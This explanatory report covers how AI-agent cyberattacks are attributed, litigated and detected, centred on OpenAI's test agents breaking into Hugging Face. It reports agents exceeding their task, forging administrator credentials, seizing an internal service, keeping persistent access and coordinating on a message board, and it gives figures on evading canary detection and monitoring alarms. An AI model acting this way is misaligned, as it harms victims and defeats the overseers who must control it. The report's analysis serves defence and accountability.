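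Investigators look first at the servers, domain names and accounts that an attacker used, because groups often reuse them. They also compare tools, especially malware that only one group is known to have. Other clues include the intruder's habits, such as working hours, typing mistakes and the order of steps, as well as the language of ransom notes and code comments. Investigators also consider who would want the stolen data. Each clue is weak by itself, but an impostor would have to fake all of them consistently.

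An attacker's habits probably lose the most value as evidence when an agent does the work. If thousands of customers use the same model, much of the style in an attack comes from the model, and agents can work at any hour. Tools lose value too, because attackers can download the same public frameworks, so finding one such as PentAGI on a server is weak evidence of who rented the server. Otto reports that Google saw PentAGI and another public framework, CAIRN, in activity against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia.

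The style of the code can still show that AI was involved. In May 2026, Google concluded that AI had helped criminals write a zero-day exploit, partly because the code had overly explanatory comments and a made-up severity rating, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026). Neither trait shows who asked for the code. Sometimes a model's comments also reveal what the attacker asked for. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) describes CANFAIL, malware used by Russia-linked hackers, in which a model had labelled blocks of code as unused filler. Google inferred that the hackers had requested decoy code to hide what the malware did.

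Infrastructure still helps investigators identify who is behind an attack, and with agents it now includes accounts with model suppliers. Motive still helps when a person wants something from the attack, as with the stolen ambulance data in Taiwan, but it can mislead when no person ordered the attack.

### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found the match

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it had plenty of evidence, including a log of more than 17,000 events (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company could tell that the attacker was a system of agents, apparently built on a framework for security research, but it did not know which model they used. It guessed that the model was either a hosted one that someone had jailbroken, meaning tricked into ignoring its safety rules, or an unrestricted open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. Both guesses were wrong,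 because the models were OpenAI's and OpenAI itself had switched off the safeguards for a test.

The agents had worked from a Modal customer's application, so the traffic did not lead straight to OpenAI. Hugging Face recovered some of the attacker's logs from that application while stopping the intrusion, according to its later technical timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. These logs were unusually good evidence for a victim to have, but they gave an incomplete picture. In the timeline, Hugging Face refers to "the agent" and concludes that it wanted to steal test solutions, whereas the transcripts showed hundreds of agents that were mainly interested in the scorer.

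On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own research systems. OpenAI says that nothing at that point connected the alert with Hugging Face.

OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents on 20 July. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files from an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, where the agents had stored material for their attacks. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to the intrusion. It had also found the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's internal software service and the same Organization 1 account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies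 this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised it was responsible. OpenAI (2026) announced this the next day.

The strength of this match depends partly on which credentials matched. The agents had used some that were already exposed on the internet, and an unrelated attacker could have found those too. Credentials from inside Hugging Face's network would be much better evidence. The Organization 1 account also had a publicly exposed credential, so OpenAI's agents may not have been the only ones able to use it. But all three overlaps are unlikely to be a coincidence, and OpenAI could check them against its records of what its agents had done. An impostor could perhaps have planted the hostname and the credentials, but could not have planted OpenAI's records.

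The companies were also lucky to trace the attack. Hugging Face had found OpenAI's hostname in its investigation, but a hostname does not necessarily reveal its owner. The two companies had spoken on 17 July, but neither noticed the connection. OpenAI had developed the models, run the agents and kept the logs, so it could confirm the whole chain on its own. An operator who had intended the attack would have been unlikely to phone the victim about the stolen credentials.

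### Two attacks that people launched

Anthropic supplied the model used in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign and could see the attackers' accounts, so it already had the link between model and account that Hugging Face lacked. It investigated outwards from those accounts, notifying affected organisations as it went. But accounts alone do not identify who is behind them, and Anthropic did not publish the evidence that led it from the accounts to the Chinese state.

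In the exploit_agent case, one of the Russian comments that Google relied on was an instruction for the user to enter access keys in a configuration file rather than in a chat. That sounds like something a coding assistant would write. If one did, the comment shows which language the user worked in, and that is still useful unless the user chose Russian to mislead investigators. Google sensibly did not name a group or a state.

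The access keys could be a better lead than the language. If investigators recovered a working key for a commercial model, the supplier could look up the account it belongs to.

| Clue | Case | How easily someone could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials that both companies held | Hugging Face | Easily if they were already public; otherwise the impostor needs access to the victim's network |
| Hostname | Hugging Face | Easily for anyone who knows it |
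| Shared storage account | Hugging Face | Easily for anyone with the exposed credential |
| Supplier's account records | GTG-1002 | Hard to alter from outside, but a false name or stolen key makes them point to the wrong person |
| Russian comments | exploit_agent | Very easily, since any current model can write them |
| Style of AI-written code | Criminals' zero-day | Easily, and it identifies no person anyway |

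### Who holds which evidence

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the victim, the model vendor and the account holder each have only part of the evidence, so none of them can reconstruct an attack alone. The victim sees the agent's actions but not the model behind them. The vendor has the model's inputs and outputs, filed under an account, but does not see what the agent did with them. The account holder controls the agent's instructions and tools, and may not want to share them.

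Investigators can already connect these pieces through legal requests and company records. Chocron and colleagues think the difficulty is doing this fast enough for large numbers of incidents. Watermarks, which are hidden patterns in a model's output, may identify the model, but thousands of accounts can use the same one, so this isn't enough to find the attacker.

Their protocol uses a "canary", a marker that investigators plant where the agent will read it. The agent passes what it reads to its model, so the marker ends up in the vendor's logs. There are four steps:

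1. **Plant the markers.** An authorised investigator, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, secretly chooses some markers and puts them in the agent's path. If the agent answers messages, the investigator can simply write to it. Otherwise, the investigator has to predict which page or machine it will visit next.
2. **Ask the vendors.** The investigator records when the agent read the markers, and sends them to each participating vendor with a narrow time window.
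3. **Search the logs.** The vendor checks every session that was active in that window and counts the markers in each.
4. **Return the matches.** The vendor ranks the sessions that contain enough markers. It can warn or suspend the account holder, or give the results to the investigator.

If the agent's owner isn't trying to hide, the marker can be an invented reference code such as RMA-7T4Q19. A criminal could have software rewrite all incoming text, which would destroy the code. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues use "semantic" canaries, features such as a caller's mood or the layout of a web page. Many sessions contain an angry caller, so the investigator relies on a combination of features. The tests on conversations had 30 possible features, so an investigator who picks five has 142,506 possible combinations, and the attacker doesn't know which one to remove.

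Any passage that the agent has read can serve as the marker, even one that nobody planted in advance, if it is long enough and unique within the time window. Hugging Face's servers must have sent OpenAI's agents a lot of unique text, so a search of OpenAI's logs for that text might have found a match before 20 July. But Hugging Face would have had to ask every plausible vendor, and OpenAI would have had to search its internal test runs as well as its customers' sessions.

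### What the tests found

The reference codes worked almost perfectly when they reached the model. Software that removed suspicious codes from the hacking agent's input also removed useful information and cut the agent's success rate on a set of hacking challenges from 46 to 27 per cent. When the software looked specifically for the reference codes, the success rate fell to 9 per cent.

The semantic canaries were less reliable. In the results below, the investigator planted five features, and the vendor reported any session that contained at least three of them for conversations, or at least four for web pages and the hacking agent.

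| | Web pages | Conversations | Hacking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked sessions found | 96.9% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Found after general rephrasing | 96.2% | 83.1% | 92.9% |
| Found after an attacker rewrote every feature on the list | 93.9% | 19.2% | 71.4% |
| Unmarked sessions matched by mistake | 10.6% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

An attacker who knows the list of possible features can therefore escape detection in most conversations. In separate tests with six features, however, rewriting to avoid detection reduced the hacking agent's success rate from 39 to 17 per cent. An attacker who can easily retry might accept the lower success rate.

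The last row of the table matters most to innocent customers. If 10,000 sessions were active in the time window, an error rate of 3.6 per cent would give the vendor about 360 false matches along with the right one. The investigator could repeat the search with new features. If the errors were independent, about 13 false matches would remain after a second search (10,000 × 0.036²) and probably none after a third, and the chance of finding the right session all three times would be about 90 per cent (0.964³). But the errors may not be independent, since a session that resembles the marked one could match every time. Chocron and colleagues present the result as a list for people to review, which seems right.

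The figures for the hacking agent are also rough. It ran on a small model, Qwen 3.5-9B, and attempted 15 purpose-built challenges. The error rate was based on only 150 unmarked sessions. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

### When no vendor can answer

The protocol works only if a vendor has logs to search. It can still work for open-weight models, because many people rent them from hosting companies that keep their own records. But an attacker who runs one on private machines leaves no such records, and BOSSAI's operator did this for all the offensive work. Attackers who want to avoid attribution therefore have a reason to accept a weaker model that they can run themselves.

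The vendor must also be honest and willing to help. Chocron and colleagues assume that it keeps its logs, searches them faithfully and doesn't warn the account holder. If a vendor in an unfriendly country reports no match, the investigator can't tell whether the agent used another model or the vendor never looked.

Correctly matching an attack to an account may lead investigators to another victim. The suspected ShinyHunters members ran attacks with an AI access key stolen from a company, so a search would have led to that company's account. If an attacker hijacked someone's agent, a search would likewise lead to the agent's owner. Finding the account would still help to stop the attack, but investigators would need other evidence to identify the attacker.

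### Making agents carry identification

Another approach is to have agents identify themselves from the start. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a system in which each agent signs its requests with a secret key, and its organisation issues a certificate that vouches for the key. An organisation that receives a request checks the signature and the certificate before its own agents act on it. Every permitted action goes into a signed log, and each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so nobody can alter an old entry without breaking the chain.

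Nguyen and Husain tested the system with 14 kinds of attack on simulated organisations. It raised the share of attacks stopped from 43 to 84 per cent. Checks on the agent's configuration stopped every attempt to swap in a different model, all of which had succeeded without them. The system made practically no difference to prompt injection, because a hijacked agent still has a valid key and certificate.

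*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes connecting each agent to a person as well. The scheme identifies the agent by its model, behaviour and keys, and adds a "delegation" layer that records which person authorised it, for what and for how long. This addresses the last step in attribution, which the canary protocol leaves to the vendor and the courts.

Unlike the canary protocol, these schemes need the cooperation of whoever runs the agent. They are useful for agents doing legitimate business with each other, but an agent that breaks in with a stolen password has no reason to present its certificate.

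### A chain of three agents

The coat forecast shows what a record of delegation could prove. Suppose the manager at the consultancy authorises agent A, until Friday, to forecast demand from public data. A asks agent B to collect sales figures, and B asks agent C to get the clothes shop's figures. Each hand-off creates a signed token that names the sender, the recipient, the task and its limits. C then breaks into the shop's database.

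If the record is complete and nobody has stolen a key, it proves that the manager authorised only the use of public data and that the task passed from A to B to C. It also shows that C exceeded its limits, but not why. B might have used a message outside the system to suggest the break-in, in which case C would look more responsible than it was.

The chain can break in several places:

- **C volunteers.** B posts the problem on a message board and C joins in without an assignment, so there is no token between them. This would have been a serious gap in July, when most of the agents apparently joined the attack on Hugging Face without an assignment.
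- **The agents share a credential.** The record then shows that one of them acted, but not which. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same credential for its software service.
- **C uses a false identity.** OpenAI's agents forged administrator credentials, and used another forged credential to download a private file from a Hugging Face user's account. A log that trusted these would name an administrator or the user.
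- **C's machine is compromised.** Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that such a machine can send false reports about which model it is running.
- **Someone deletes the end of the log.** Removing an entry from the middle breaks the chain of fingerprints, but cutting off the newest entries leaves a shorter log that still looks valid, unless another copy exists.
- **A thief logs in as the manager.** All the tokens are then genuine, and they lead to the wrong person. Ramil and colleagues leave stolen employee credentials outside their threat model.

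Nguyen and Husain's prototype would not fully record this example even if nothing went wrong. Its log does not yet include who delegated to whom, and it checks an agent's certificate and configuration only when a request first enters the group of organisations. They left delegation tokens to real deployments because a single program in their simulation had access to every request.

The record would also be at the consultancy, while the shop would have only the traces of a break-in. To ask for the record, the shop would first have to find out that the consultancy was involved, perhaps through a vendor's search for text that C had read. The vendor could lead the shop to the consultancy's account, and the record might then show which agent had acted and what the manager had authorised.

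## Legal responsibility when no person ordered the attack

Suppose the clothes shop gets the consultancy's records and learns that agent C copied its customer database. C is not a legal person and owns nothing, so the shop can't sue it and the police can't charge it. Someone else must be held responsible for the theft, perhaps the manager, the consultancy or the company that developed the model. Who is responsible depends on what each of them knew, intended or neglected, and a log of the agents' actions shows only part of this.

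### Intent in computer crime law

For most serious crimes, prosecutors must prove what the accused intended or knew, as well as what the accused did. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The Act also covers damage to computers. Someone who causes damage recklessly can be guilty, but only if they accessed the computer intentionally.

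People who launch attacks with agents easily meet this test. A thief who tells an orchestrator to steal customer records from any clothes shop intends unauthorised access, even without knowing which shop will be attacked. Federal law also treats anyone who wilfully causes someone else to commit a crime as having committed it directly.

Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) describes the July attack as "harm without malicious intent". Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Act, and compares the attack to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released the worm in 1988, and it disabled thousands of computers. He argued that he meant no damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction because the law at the time required only that he intended the access, and he had written the worm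 to enter computers he had no right to use. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended any access to Hugging Face's servers, so a commenter on Schneier's post is probably right that the case looks more like recklessness.

Many of the agents recognised that they were exceeding their task, but this doesn't show that OpenAI had criminal intent, because a company normally acquires intent through its employees and an AI agent is not an employee. Prosecutors might have more success with wilful blindness, which applies when someone strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it. They would need evidence that a particular person at OpenAI suspected that agents were breaking into other companies and chose not to check.

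Australia has a similar offence, which requires that the accused intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. But its federal criminal code also allows prosecutors to prove a company's intent by showing that its "corporate culture" encouraged or tolerated the offence. That might suit a case like the Medicare portal better than American law does. However, an employee, officer or agent of the company must still have committed the act, and the code was written with human agents in mind.

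### Negligence, defective products and dangerous activities

A victim seeking compensation doesn't usually have to prove intent. The hacking Act allows civil claims, but they require the same mental state as the crimes, and the Act excludes claims for negligently designed software. General tort law offers more promising claims.

| Type of claim | What the victim must prove | Main difficulty after an agent's attack |
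|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant had a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and so caused the loss | Courts often refuse claims for purely financial losses |
| Product liability | A defect in a product caused the harm, even if the maker was careful | A model in internal testing is not yet on sale, and courts disagree about whether software is a product |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The activity was abnormally dangerous and caused the harm, however careful the defendant was | American courts generally look for a risk of physical harm |

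In California, people are responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill", according to an analysis by the California Legislature. American judges sometimes assess care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected loss, which is the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose the consultancy could have limited its agents to approved websites for $2,000 a year, and that without this limit the shop had a 1 per cent chance each year of a $500,000 loss from a break-in. The expected loss was 0.01 × $500,000 = $5,000 a year, which is more than the precaution cost, so the consultancy was negligent under this test. If the chance was 0.1 per cent, the expected loss was $500 a year, and the shop would have to bear its own loss.

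After earlier incidents, a careful company should assume a higher probability of an attack in this calculation. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out that OpenAI had co-authored a paper predicting this kind of behaviour. So OpenAI could hardly argue that a break-in was unforeseeable, though it could argue that it had taken reasonable precautions.

Product liability fits the coat forecast better than the July attack, since the consultancy's agents ran on a model that somebody sold. From 9 December 2026, a new European Union directive treats software as a product. But only individuals can claim compensation under it, and only for certain kinds of harm, including the destruction or corruption of personal data. Copying a database neither destroys nor corrupts it, so the directive would not help the shop.

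Strict liability resembles the old rule for wild animals, under which someone who keeps a bear pays for the harm it does even if the cage was well built. The Next Web's headline *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* (2026) goes on to call the AI "more like a bear". Strict liability would compensate victims even when the developer had been careful. It would give developers a reason to run fewer risky tests, but it would also make them pay for accidents that no reasonable precaution could have prevented.

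Hugging Face has asked OpenAI to make amends, including computing power for building defences, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The article argues that OpenAI owes more if the machine escaped on its own, and perhaps only an apology if an engineer misconfigured the test environment. This may be true in public relations, but the reverse would be closer to the truth in a negligence case, because a misconfigured environment is evidence of carelessness and OpenAI could defend itself by showing that nobody could have prevented the escape.

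Companies that use agents but don't develop them may face more liability than they expect. According to The Next Web, the lawyer Ilia Kolochenko told The Register that a company is fully liable if its security testing tool goes wrong, even when the tool runs on someone else's model. Suing the supplier rarely works because of the disclaimers in the contract, so the company might have to pay for a flaw that only the developer could have fixed.

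### The lawsuits against OpenAI

On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed the first lawsuit over the July attack. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing someone to do so. LASST is seeking a court order against further unauthorised access, but no damages.

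LASST relies on California *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability, and the law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The ban probably won't decide this case, because it only removes a defence, and LASST must still prove as part of its own claim that OpenAI acted knowingly. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. But knowing that agents misused an internal service is different from knowing that they were inside Hugging Face's network.

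LASST also has to show that it was injured itself, and it cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the attack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. Hugging Face would be a more obvious plaintiff, but it has not sued. OpenAI calls LASST's case "completely without merit".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, avoided most of these problems in the state's own lawsuit, filed in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and relies on two statutes that don't require proof that OpenAI wanted its agents to attack anyone. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law allows the state to act against interference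 with rights that a whole community shares.

The state makes three main allegations:

- **Danger.** OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable".
- **Deception.** OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, but broke its own internal policies and pressed on despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.
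- **Obstruction.** OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the state accuses it of withholding details of other incidents.

The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). These incidents may vary greatly in seriousness, and even the July attack was not a loss of control in Ee and colleagues' stricter sense.

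California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the nuisance, repay money it obtained improperly, and give up profits from the violations. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would owe 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, which is less than OpenAI said it was spending per day to review its agents' activity. But California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people who received a misleading statement. If a million customers received one, the maximum would be $5 billion.

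OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit seems to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes Pusateri as saying that the company has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. These steps could help OpenAI argue that no nuisance remains to remove. His point about other labs is a weaker defense, because a problem known to the whole industry is easier to foresee.

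*California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reports that Bonta was still promoting the new lawsuit in a newsletter on 22 November. The case is at an early stage, and the state has not yet proved its allegations. The nuisance claim may be the hardest part, since the July attack mainly harmed one company, but California argues that everyone who uses a connected computer has to bear the cost of protection against such experiments.

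Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of states demanding answers from OpenAI. Florida had already sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over ChatGPT, with claims including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026). In September, Florida asked for an order blocking the development of models without independent oversight. Bot Mutiny reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed the same month that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential harm to consumers. In Australia, a parliamentary inquiry has questioned OpenAI, and government investigators have examined the Medicare access. Hugging Face reported the July attack to law enforcement, but no criminal charges against OpenAI are publicly known in either country.

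### Attacks that involve a state

In international law, a company's nationality does not make its actions those of its government. The usual rules are in the articles on state responsibility that the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Under Article 8, the conduct of private people counts as the state's if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Schneier suggests that the July attack would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. That may be right politically, even if the Chinese government would not have been legally responsible.

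The International Court of Justice set a high standard for control in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. But the court held that the United States was not responsible for the contras' abuses, because there was no proof that it had "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but non-binding work by a group of legal experts, applies the same approach to cyberattacks. Under this approach, supplying a hacking group with tools does not by itself make a state responsible for the group's attacks.

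Article 8 refers to "a person or group of persons", and an agent is neither. Suppose an intelligence service orders its agent only to copy files from a foreign ministry, but the agent also breaks into a hospital whose network is connected to the ministry's. The agent is probably best understood as the service's equipment. Under Articles 4 and 7, a state is responsible for its own services even when their officials exceed their authority, so the hospital break-in would also be the state's act. The rule was written for officials, but it would be odd if a state could escape responsibility because a machine exceeded its orders instead.

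The state's responsibility is less certain if it hired a private company to run the agent. Under the Commission's commentary, this depends on whether the unauthorised conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. Breaking into the hospital to reach the ministry seems incidental, but using the hospital's computers to mine cryptocurrency does not. If the state had effective control of the operation itself, it remains responsible even if the company or its agent ignored particular instructions.

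Delegation across borders complicates responsibility further. A state's agent might start subagents on rented servers in a second country and persuade an agent belonging to a company in a third country to help. The subagents are the state's equipment, just like the agent that started them, wherever the servers are. But the company never received instructions, and the state may not know that the company's agent is involved. If the state's agent hijacked the company's agent and gave it orders, it was using that agent as a tool. If it only described an interesting target and the company's agent chose to join in, effective control would be very hard to prove. A state might therefore have an incentive to give vague orders and let its agents recruit helpers.

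The main alternative is due diligence, a duty that doesn't depend on who controlled the attack. In 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. For cyberattacks, the *Tallinn Manual* interprets this as a duty to take feasible measures against serious operations that a state knows or should know about. For example, the second country would have to shut down the rented servers once the victim told it about them.

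States disagree about whether this duty is binding in cyberspace. France, the Netherlands and Japan have said it is, while Britain and Israel have expressed doubts. The duty is also better suited to long campaigns than to fast ones. The July attack had been over for a week before even OpenAI realised that it was responsible. A victim of such a fast attack would have needed a general duty to prevent attacks in advance, which the *Tallinn* experts rejected.

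### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", because people deserve blame only for what they can control and foresee, and nobody can fully predict what such a machine will do after training. Robert Sparrow applied this argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He found it unfair to blame the programmer or the commanding officer for a choice the machine had made, and pointless to punish the machine.

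California Attorney General Rob Bonta said at a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). On this view, OpenAI is responsible because of its earlier decisions to train persistent models, remove their filters and run them with inadequate monitoring. We can likewise blame drunk drivers for deciding to drive, even if they couldn't control their cars at the moment of a crash.

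The way people describe an attack can obscure those choices. *The rise of AI ‘civilizations’ and the fall of corporate responsibility*, summarised by the news site AInauten, warns that such language can shift responsibility from a company to the AI it built. Even when an agent chose the target, the developer can be responsible for making that choice possible.

The argument that a developer is responsible because of its earlier choices is convincing for OpenAI, which had warnings and could have acted on them. But it makes OpenAI responsible for taking a risk, which is a lesser responsibility than being responsible for the break-in. Similarly, we don't usually convict a drunk driver who kills someone of murder. Drunk driving is itself a crime, but American hacking law has no similar crime of recklessly running agents without adequate containment, so a developer may have done something seriously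 wrong without committing a hacking offence. Legislators could create such a crime, and it could apply even if no agent attacked anyone.

The argument is also weaker when the developer and the user were both careful. If an agent still breaks into a shop's computer systems, perhaps nobody deserves blame, and the shop could get compensation only through strict liability or insurance.

The hardest case may be an attack by agents that belong to 40 different companies and meet on a public message board. Each company might have been slightly careless, but none could have foreseen the attack or caused it alone. In a 1980 civil case, California's Supreme Court allowed people harmed by the drug DES to claim damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, because the victims could not tell whose pills had caused their injuries. A court might similarly divide the damages from an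 attack among the companies whose agents took part. Criminal law has no comparable way to divide guilt, because prosecutors must prove each defendant's own intent.

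## Detecting attacks run by agents

Courts and investigators can't act on an attack until somebody notices it. That can happen in the victim's network, in the records of the company that supplies the model, or on the systems of the operator, meaning whoever runs the agents. As with attribution, the victim and the supplier each have only part of the evidence. The operator can see nearly everything, but this doesn't help defenders if the operator is a criminal.

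| Attack | Victim's network | Model supplier's records | Operator's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic notified the affected organisations | Anthropic detected the activity and traced the accounts | Out of defenders' reach |
| CyberStrikeAI in Japan | Several organisations reported data leaks | None available, as the models are unknown | TrendAI examined exposed servers |
| BOSSAI | No public account | Commercial models refused to attack; local models left no supplier records | Acronis examined exposed infrastructure |
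| Hugging Face | AI connected several weak signals | OpenAI was both supplier and operator | Alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July |

### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face said in its disclosure that it used a language model to sort through the output of its security tools, and that the combination of several signals exposed the intrusion. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the agents' reconnaissance consisted of low-confidence probes, each below the level at which staff would investigate.

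A made-up example shows why it helps to combine weak signals. Suppose an attacker controls one of a company's 1,000 machines. The company watches for five warning signs, such as a login at an odd hour. On any day, each sign appears on 5 per cent of the healthy machines and has a 60 per cent chance of appearing on the compromised one.

- If staff investigate every machine that shows one particular sign, they get about 50 false alarms a day and have a 60 per cent chance of finding the attacker.
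- If they investigate only machines that show at least three of the five signs, they get about one false alarm a day and have a 68 per cent chance of finding the attacker.

The calculation assumes that the signs are independent. That assumption may be wrong on a developer's machine, where one coding agent doing ordinary work could produce several signs at once.

At Hugging Face, the signals did not lead to a quick response. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that several tools raised signals, but that nothing raised their priority or connected them during the attack. TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that the AI did connect the signals, but that the on-call team received no alert. Hugging Face has since changed its system to page someone within minutes of a serious signal on any day of the week, which fits TechTrenches'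 account slightly better. The agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server on the afternoon of Saturday 11 July, and their last recorded action came about 46 hours later.

### Why volume is a poor alarm

Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), reconstructs about 17,600 actions and groups them into roughly 6,280 clusters. The summary that Schneier quotes covers 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, or about 108 hours. The average rate was about 163 actions an hour, or one every 22 seconds.

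No person could keep up that rate for four and a half days, but backup software or a single busy coding agent can easily exceed it. By noze's daily counts, the agents' average rose from about 47 actions an hour on 10 July, when they were mostly doing reconnaissance, to 320 an hour on 11 July, when they broke in. An alarm set at the overall average would probably not have gone off during most of the reconnaissance.

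Hugging Face could not have measured the full rate at the time, because it learned about much of the activity only from the logs it recovered from the Modal customer's application.

Most of the agents' actions "went nowhere", according to Hugging Face's account in Fortune (2026). Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face describing the successful path as "hidden inside the noise generated by the thousands of failed ones". The agents also did little of the damage that often gives intruders away. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told reporters that every destructive command the agents sent to cloud services was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out.

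Companies also receive more and more alerts about their own employees' agents. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) describes a review of about 16.9 million security alerts, of which about 73,000 involved AI. The number of AI-related alerts grew by 685 per cent between February and June 2026. Of the 73,000, 94.1 per cent were noise and 5.8 per cent were genuine risks, such as a coding agent running with its safeguards switched off. Only 0.02 per cent, or about 15 alerts, were real attacks, so a team that investigated every AI-related alert would go through about 5,000 for each attack it found.

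Coding agents cause many of these alerts because they read stored credentials, download software and open network connections as part of their work. An intruder does the same things at the start of an attack.

Elastic, which sells detection software, recommends watching for outcomes instead. Its rules flag a program that collects credentials, unusual use of those credentials, or a data-processing program that suddenly starts running commands. They apply even when the program is an approved agent. This seems sensible, because an attacker who tries thousands of approaches still has to produce one of these outcomes to get much further. But Elastic demonstrated its product on a mock-data replay of the July attack, and it does not claim its rules would have caught everything the agents tried.

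### Models that refused to investigate

Reviewing 17,600 actions by hand was impractical, so Hugging Face gave the log to AI agents. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from false leads. Hugging Face says this took hours rather than the usual days.

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, which noze identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The analysis required sending them real attack commands, and the suppliers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company again.

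Investigators needed GLM-5.2 partly because the agents had encrypted much of their traffic. A plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze, and investigators found the rest after the model helped them decode the traffic. A company that relied on the plain search might have left most of the stolen credentials working, unless it replaced credentials more broadly as a precaution, as Hugging Face began to do.

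If suppliers simply relaxed the filters, attackers could get help by posing as investigators, much as the GTG-1002 operators got Claude's help by posing as security testers. Hugging Face says it isn't arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

### OpenAI's three alerts

According to OpenAI, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and getting unauthorised internet access around 26 May. This was more than six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

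On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported a port sweep on the research network, meaning that something was checking other machines for services it could connect to. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym test. They also found that the agents were using the internal software service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

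The next alert came on 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had crashed the service. This time responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it and created an account to keep their access. OpenAI took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw they had used. It resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

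The third alert, on 19 July, led OpenAI to the connection with Hugging Face, but the attack had ended six days earlier.

The first two alerts were accurate, but people mainly had trouble interpreting them. A hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so a port sweep during one can look like a sign that the test is working. The crash drew attention to a software flaw, and OpenAI repaired it, which might have kept out a human intruder for a while. But OpenAI then restarted the tests with very persistent agents and many of the same unsolvable tasks, so the agents had good reason to look for another flaw.

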